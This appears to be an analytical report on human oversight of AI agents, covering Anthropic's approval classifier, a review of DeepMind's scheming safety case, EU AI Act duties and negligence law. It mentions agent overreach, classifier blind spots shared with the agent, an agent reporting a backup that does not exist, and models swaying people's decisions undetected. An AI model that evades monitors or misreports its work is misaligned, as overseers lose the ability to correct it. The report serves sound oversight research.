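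When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's system returns to manual approval. If wrongful blocks were independent, the chance of three consecutive actions all being wrongly blocked would be about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore almost always mean that the agent is persisting with something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same task. Either is a good reason to involve a person. But dangerous actions that the classifier allows don't count towards these limits, so the user gets no warning of them.

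Anthropic's main argument is that, in its experiment, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also reports that business users of automated approval submit about 25% more code changes, though those users chose to adopt it and may already have been more productive.

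Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign the work so that people remain capable of overseeing agents. Their proposals fall into six groups:

- Deliberate friction, such as asking a reviewer what evidence would change their mind.
- Better choice of decisions, including envelopes, automated checks and review of related changes in batches.
- Monitoring of review times, refusals and responses to planted errors.
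- Training, including regular work without AI.
- Breaks, rotation and shared shifts.
- Roles in which reviewers have the right expertise and no incentive to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, while a search engine only returns results for them to judge. They also doubt that better displays will be enough, since a worn-out reviewer won't read them carefully. Their most distinctive concern is that developers may use people's approvals to train agents. Tired reviewers who approve confident summaries could teach agents to produce more of them. The risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it.

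Although their conclusions differ, both sides favor automated checks and fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues see those checks as a supplement to human review, whereas Anthropic uses its classifier to replace most of it. Anthropic compared the classifier with people answering ordinary prompts, so its experiment doesn't show how well reviewers would do if they were trained, rested and given better prompts. But Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their proposals together, and they concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measurements. Neither side's evidence suggests that a person could carefully review thousands of commands a day.

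Automated approval has a weakness of its own. A classifier built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the agent, which is the problem of dependence between two human reviewers in another form. Ghanem proposes measuring it with a ratio:

> coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on errors from other sources

A ratio of 1 means the checker is independent of the agent, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. Ghanem cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining five models' programs by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent models. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

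Anthropic's figures allow a very rough estimate. The classifier missed 17% of real overreach by Claude and 11% of the dangerous commands that experimenters planted, a ratio of about 1.5. But there were only 52 real cases, and the planted commands may have been easier to recognise, so the difference doesn't show that the errors are shared. A proper test would compare errors of similar difficulty.

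Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so they cannot lead it to misclassify a command as safe. The two models could still have similar blind spots from training. A rule that blocks any deletion without a tested backup would not share those blind spots, but it covers only one kind of mistake.

How often an automated approver intervenes is a poor measure of its quality. In tests reported in *Shall We Approve?*, one approver, TS-Guard, blocked at least one command in 87% of tasks but blocked the command that caused the harm in only 9% of dangerous tasks. Another, Caper, blocked the harmful command in 84% of them.

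There is a strong case for automating the approval of frequent, reversible commands, but Anthropic still advises users to review rare and irreversible actions themselves. Users who have stopped approving anything else will get little practice for those decisions, so the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose are most needed there.

### Showing that oversight works

A developer who claims that operators catch 90% of dangerous actions can test the claim with planted faults. If the operators catch 29 in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that their catch rate is at least 90%. If they miss one, the developer needs 46 faults in total to support the same claim. The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and representative of real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses, which should be more realistic than invented faults.

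Stop drills can test response times in the same way. The clock should start when the simulated fault begins and run until the agent has stopped, so that the result includes monitoring lag. If 59 drills in a row finish within the time available, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such responses would finish in time. Some drills should take place at night or while the engineer is busy with another problem.

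The developer must also specify the oversight it is testing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. To cause such harm under similar oversight, a model would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

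Barrett and colleagues objected that the safety case did not specify how this oversight would work, including the reviewers' roles, who could approve actions, how quickly anyone could intervene, and how they would escalate a problem or shut the model down. They also pointed out that the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures caused enormous losses under ordinary oversight without anyone acting covertly. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which gave another reason to doubt the oversight.

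Google DeepMind had acknowledged several weaknesses in its assumptions about oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. An abstract description of oversight may be enough for research, but nobody can test whether unspecified oversight is adequate for a real deployment.

For the server agent, a company could fill the same gaps like this:

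| Missing detail | Possible specification |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | The on-call engineer, who watches no other agent |
| Authority | The engineer approves final deletions; only the head of operations can change the envelope |
| Time to intervene | The engineer can cancel any deletion during its 15-minute hold |
| Escalation | A second engineer gets the alert if the first hasn't responded in five minutes |
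| Shutdown | Either engineer can withdraw the agent's access, which also cancels pending deletions |

Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to state which changes would invalidate a safety case. Here, a new model, wider permissions or a second agent for the same engineer would each require repeating the planted-fault tests and the drills.

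## What does the law expect of operators, and who answers when they fail?

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two kinds of company. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. When a hospital buys a scan-reading tool, the tool's maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The radiologist who oversees the tool as an employee has no separate duties under these rules. (The Act itself uses "operator" for companies such as providers and deployers, not for the person who watches.)

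The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it may present a risk even when used correctly. The article lets deployers organise their own staff, so it sets no limit on how long an operator may watch or how many systems one person may cover. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,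 with lower limits for smaller firms.

### When the duties apply

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
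|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and border control (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A company could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without either article applying, as long as the design stays much the same.

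The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The server agent from the earlier examples would probably fall outside both articles. Restarting programs and deleting old files is not a listed use, and according to the amendment, software meant only for automation or efficiency does not perform a safety function. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person oversees it. The law firm Arthur Cox draws this point from the Commission's draft guidelines, which treat human oversight as a condition of compliance.

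### What the duties take for granted

Each demand depends on an assumption about what people can do:

| The law's demand | What it presumes | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system and detect anomalies | Attention lasts, even when faults are rare | Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals within half an hour |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness reduces the bias | Urging those volunteers to be attentive had no effect |
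| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations help people recognise errors | Across 106 experiments, explanations made no significant difference on average |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | There is time to act, or the effect can be undone | The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Stopping is safe | A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance |
| Have two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification | They make different mistakes | Whatever fools one reviewer may fool the other |
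| Assign trained, competent people | Training predicts how they will work later | Uber's test driver had completed three weeks of training |

Neither article expressly requires anyone to test these assumptions. Article 9 requires providers to test that a high-risk system complies with the Act's technical requirements, including those in Article 14. A regulator could reasonably read this as a duty to test oversight with real people. But the Act doesn't specify how many people, what share of errors they must catch or how quickly they must respond.

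Official guidance has not yet filled these gaps. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the duties to later guidelines. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency advises companies to design systems whose reasoning and results people can interpret.

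A draft European standard looks more promising because it addresses the operator's limits. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition published by Germany's standards body, DIN, has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias and situations where a person cannot intervene in real time. DIN accepted public comments on the draft until October 7, 2026. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

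That presumption won't settle every dispute. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, expect courts to have to decide whether particular arrangements are effective. They find Article 14 uneven. It specifies a stop button but leaves "understanding" vague. It also singles out automation bias while omitting exhaustion and motivation, and covers the system's output but not its input. An operator who doesn't know that a scan belongs to another patient could interpret the tool's output correctly and still approve the wrong diagnosis.

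### Regulators that test the user

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what evidence it expects about the people who will use a device. The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those in which a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. Setting the dose on an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into the bloodstream, is a critical task.

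The manufacturer then tests the final design with people who represent its real users, under realistic conditions and with the training they would get. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each user group, so a pump for both nurses and patients at home should be tested with at least 30. The manufacturer records errors, close calls and difficulties, asks participants what went wrong, and either changes the design or justifies the remaining risk. The FDA reviews the results before it allows the device on the market. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that does not follow it needs another way to satisfy the agency.

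A test with 15 people is good at finding common problems. If a confusing display misleads one user in five, there is a 96% chance that at least one participant will make the mistake. If it misleads one in 100, the chance is only 14%. A short test also can't show how well someone will watch for rare faults after six months on the job.

The NRC's guide for reviewing control rooms, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), calls for testing whole crews in a realistic simulator. Crews who resemble the plant's future operators work through normal operation, accidents and equipment failures. The control room's designers may not serve as the test crew. The plant's developer sets pass criteria in advance and must resolve any failure to meet them.

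Under this approach, the provider of a hiring tool would have recruiters use the final version with their usual workload. The provider would plant unfair rankings among fair ones and report how many the recruiters corrected.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues for demanding such evidence. He examined 41 policies and found two problems. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice and often fail to improve the result.

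The second is that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt. Suppose a city wants software that predicts which benefit claims are fraudulent, and critics object that it is often wrong. The city can answer that a caseworker makes every final decision. If the caseworker catches few errors, the city has overcome the objection while leaving most of the errors in place. When a wrongful refusal comes to light, the city and the vendor can both blame the caseworker who signed it.

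Green would place the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the justification. This suits a benefits agency better than a company whose coding agent gets a new model every few months, because an approval could be out of date by the time it was granted. Such a company could still justify using the agent and test its reviewers before relying on them.

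In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names the shifting of blame that worries Green. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A co-pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid. It returned when the nose came down, so lowering the nose, which was the correct action, seemed to bring the problem back.

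The pilots made serious errors, but Elish objects that public accounts tended to cover only those errors. Automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them when the instruments were unreliable.

Other operators risk blame whether they follow a system or override it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. They may be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is harmed, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Fear of blame may then affect which errors operators correct. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because they expect trouble justifying the change.

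### What review can do besides catch errors

Defenders of human oversight reply that somebody has to be answerable. A family refused housing can't question a model under oath or vote it out of office. AESIA argues that control should never pass entirely to an AI system, partly so that responsibility can be assigned. This supports naming a responsible person, who could be the director who chose the software, but it doesn't justify choosing the most junior employee involved in the decision.

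People may also want a human hearing for its own sake. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the result. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list correcting errors, protecting dignity and justifying decisions among the roles a human can play. Suppose 1,000 people appeal a refusal and a reviewer changes only ten decisions. The review may seem like a lot of work for few corrections, but it can still give the other 990 people a chance to be heard and an explanation they can challenge.

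Appeals also avoid some weaknesses of live monitoring. The reviewer may have days instead of seconds, and the applicant can supply facts that the AI never had, so the second check depends less on the first. But a reviewer who always confirms the AI's answer provides only the appearance of a hearing, and an appeal is little use to someone who is irreversibly harmed before it is decided.

There is also evidence that reviewers sometimes catch errors in live decisions. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about each family to check the score against.

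### When is it fair to blame the operator?

Sterz and colleagues set out three conditions for holding an operator morally responsible. The operator must have the causal power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation and what to do about it, and have the self-control to choose an action and carry it out. Effective oversight also requires fitting intentions, but moral responsibility does not, so an operator who could prevent harm but doesn't care to is ineffective and still fully to blame.

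The conditions give different answers in different cases:

| Operator | Causal power | Knowledge | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who needs four minutes when the last copy disappears after three | No | Too late | Yes |
| Engineer whose agent reports a backup that doesn't exist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operator who has been awake for 24 hours | Yes | Reduced | Reduced |
| Engineer who sees the danger and ignores it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

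Only the last engineer clearly deserves the blame. The second might also deserve blame if checking the backup was easy and part of the job, because people can be at fault for not finding out. Several parties can meet the conditions at once, so blaming an operator need not excuse the company. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal definitions of responsibility vary and may differ from theirs.

Uber's test driver in Tempe is a harder case. Sterz and colleagues say that human oversight of automated vehicles is ineffective if the task is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Htin similarly attributes the driver's distraction to the vigilance decrement, but streaming a show throughout the trip was her choice. Uber also had causal power and knowledge, since it decided how many people sat in the car and could have watched the recordings of its drivers.

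In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Only the driver was convicted, although the NTSB had found that Uber's poor supervision contributed to the crash. That outcome fits Elish's description well, but her guilty plea doesn't establish how much of the fault was hers and how much was Uber's.

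A civil jury can divide fault between an operator and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did so over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had looked down for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

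Legislators can also decide in advance who is responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. That person becomes responsible again once the time allowed for taking over after a transition demand has ended.

### A proposal for negligence law

Htin's proposal, published in 2026 by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, would have courts examine the companies' choices more closely. It starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

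> B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the company with the server agent has a 2% chance each year of losing a database worth $2 million, an expected loss of $40,000 a year. If holding every deletion for 15 minutes would remove almost all of that risk and cost $5,000, leaving out the hold is negligent. The law would not require a second engineer on duty around the clock, which would cost $800,000.

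The answer depends on whose precautions a court considers. If it considers only the engineer's, the engineer should have read 2,880 changes carefully each shift, which nobody can do. Htin argues that the burden on a human checker can become effectively infinite, especially when a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns that doctors can't see. A court may then excuse everyone, or infer from the accident that somebody must have been careless.

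Htin would replace this undefined burden with three duties:

- Deployers must design the operator's job around human abilities. For example, a judge might record their reasoning before seeing a risk score, and staff would train on the system's failures as well as its normal operation.
- Developers must show that their systems are technically robust. After a harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
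- Both must monitor the system after release and report serious failures and near misses to a shared database. Once a failure is on record there, other companies could no longer call it unforeseeable.

The presumption resembles one in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the injured person to prove and they show that it is likely.

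Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. He argues that strict liability for rare, unforeseeable harms would discourage innovation, and that negligence fits systems that change after release because it can impose a continuing duty to monitor them. But under negligence, some victims of a careful company would receive no compensation.

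Parts of the proposal rely on the wrong evidence. Htin would count it as a breach of duty if a high-stakes system lacked aids such as maps of the data that influenced its answer, but such explanations don't reliably improve decisions. A developer could also gain protection by documenting that it followed a standard, even if nobody had checked whether operators could catch the system's errors. Courts could instead ask both companies for the results of tests with planted faults, run under the operator's actual workload and time limits.
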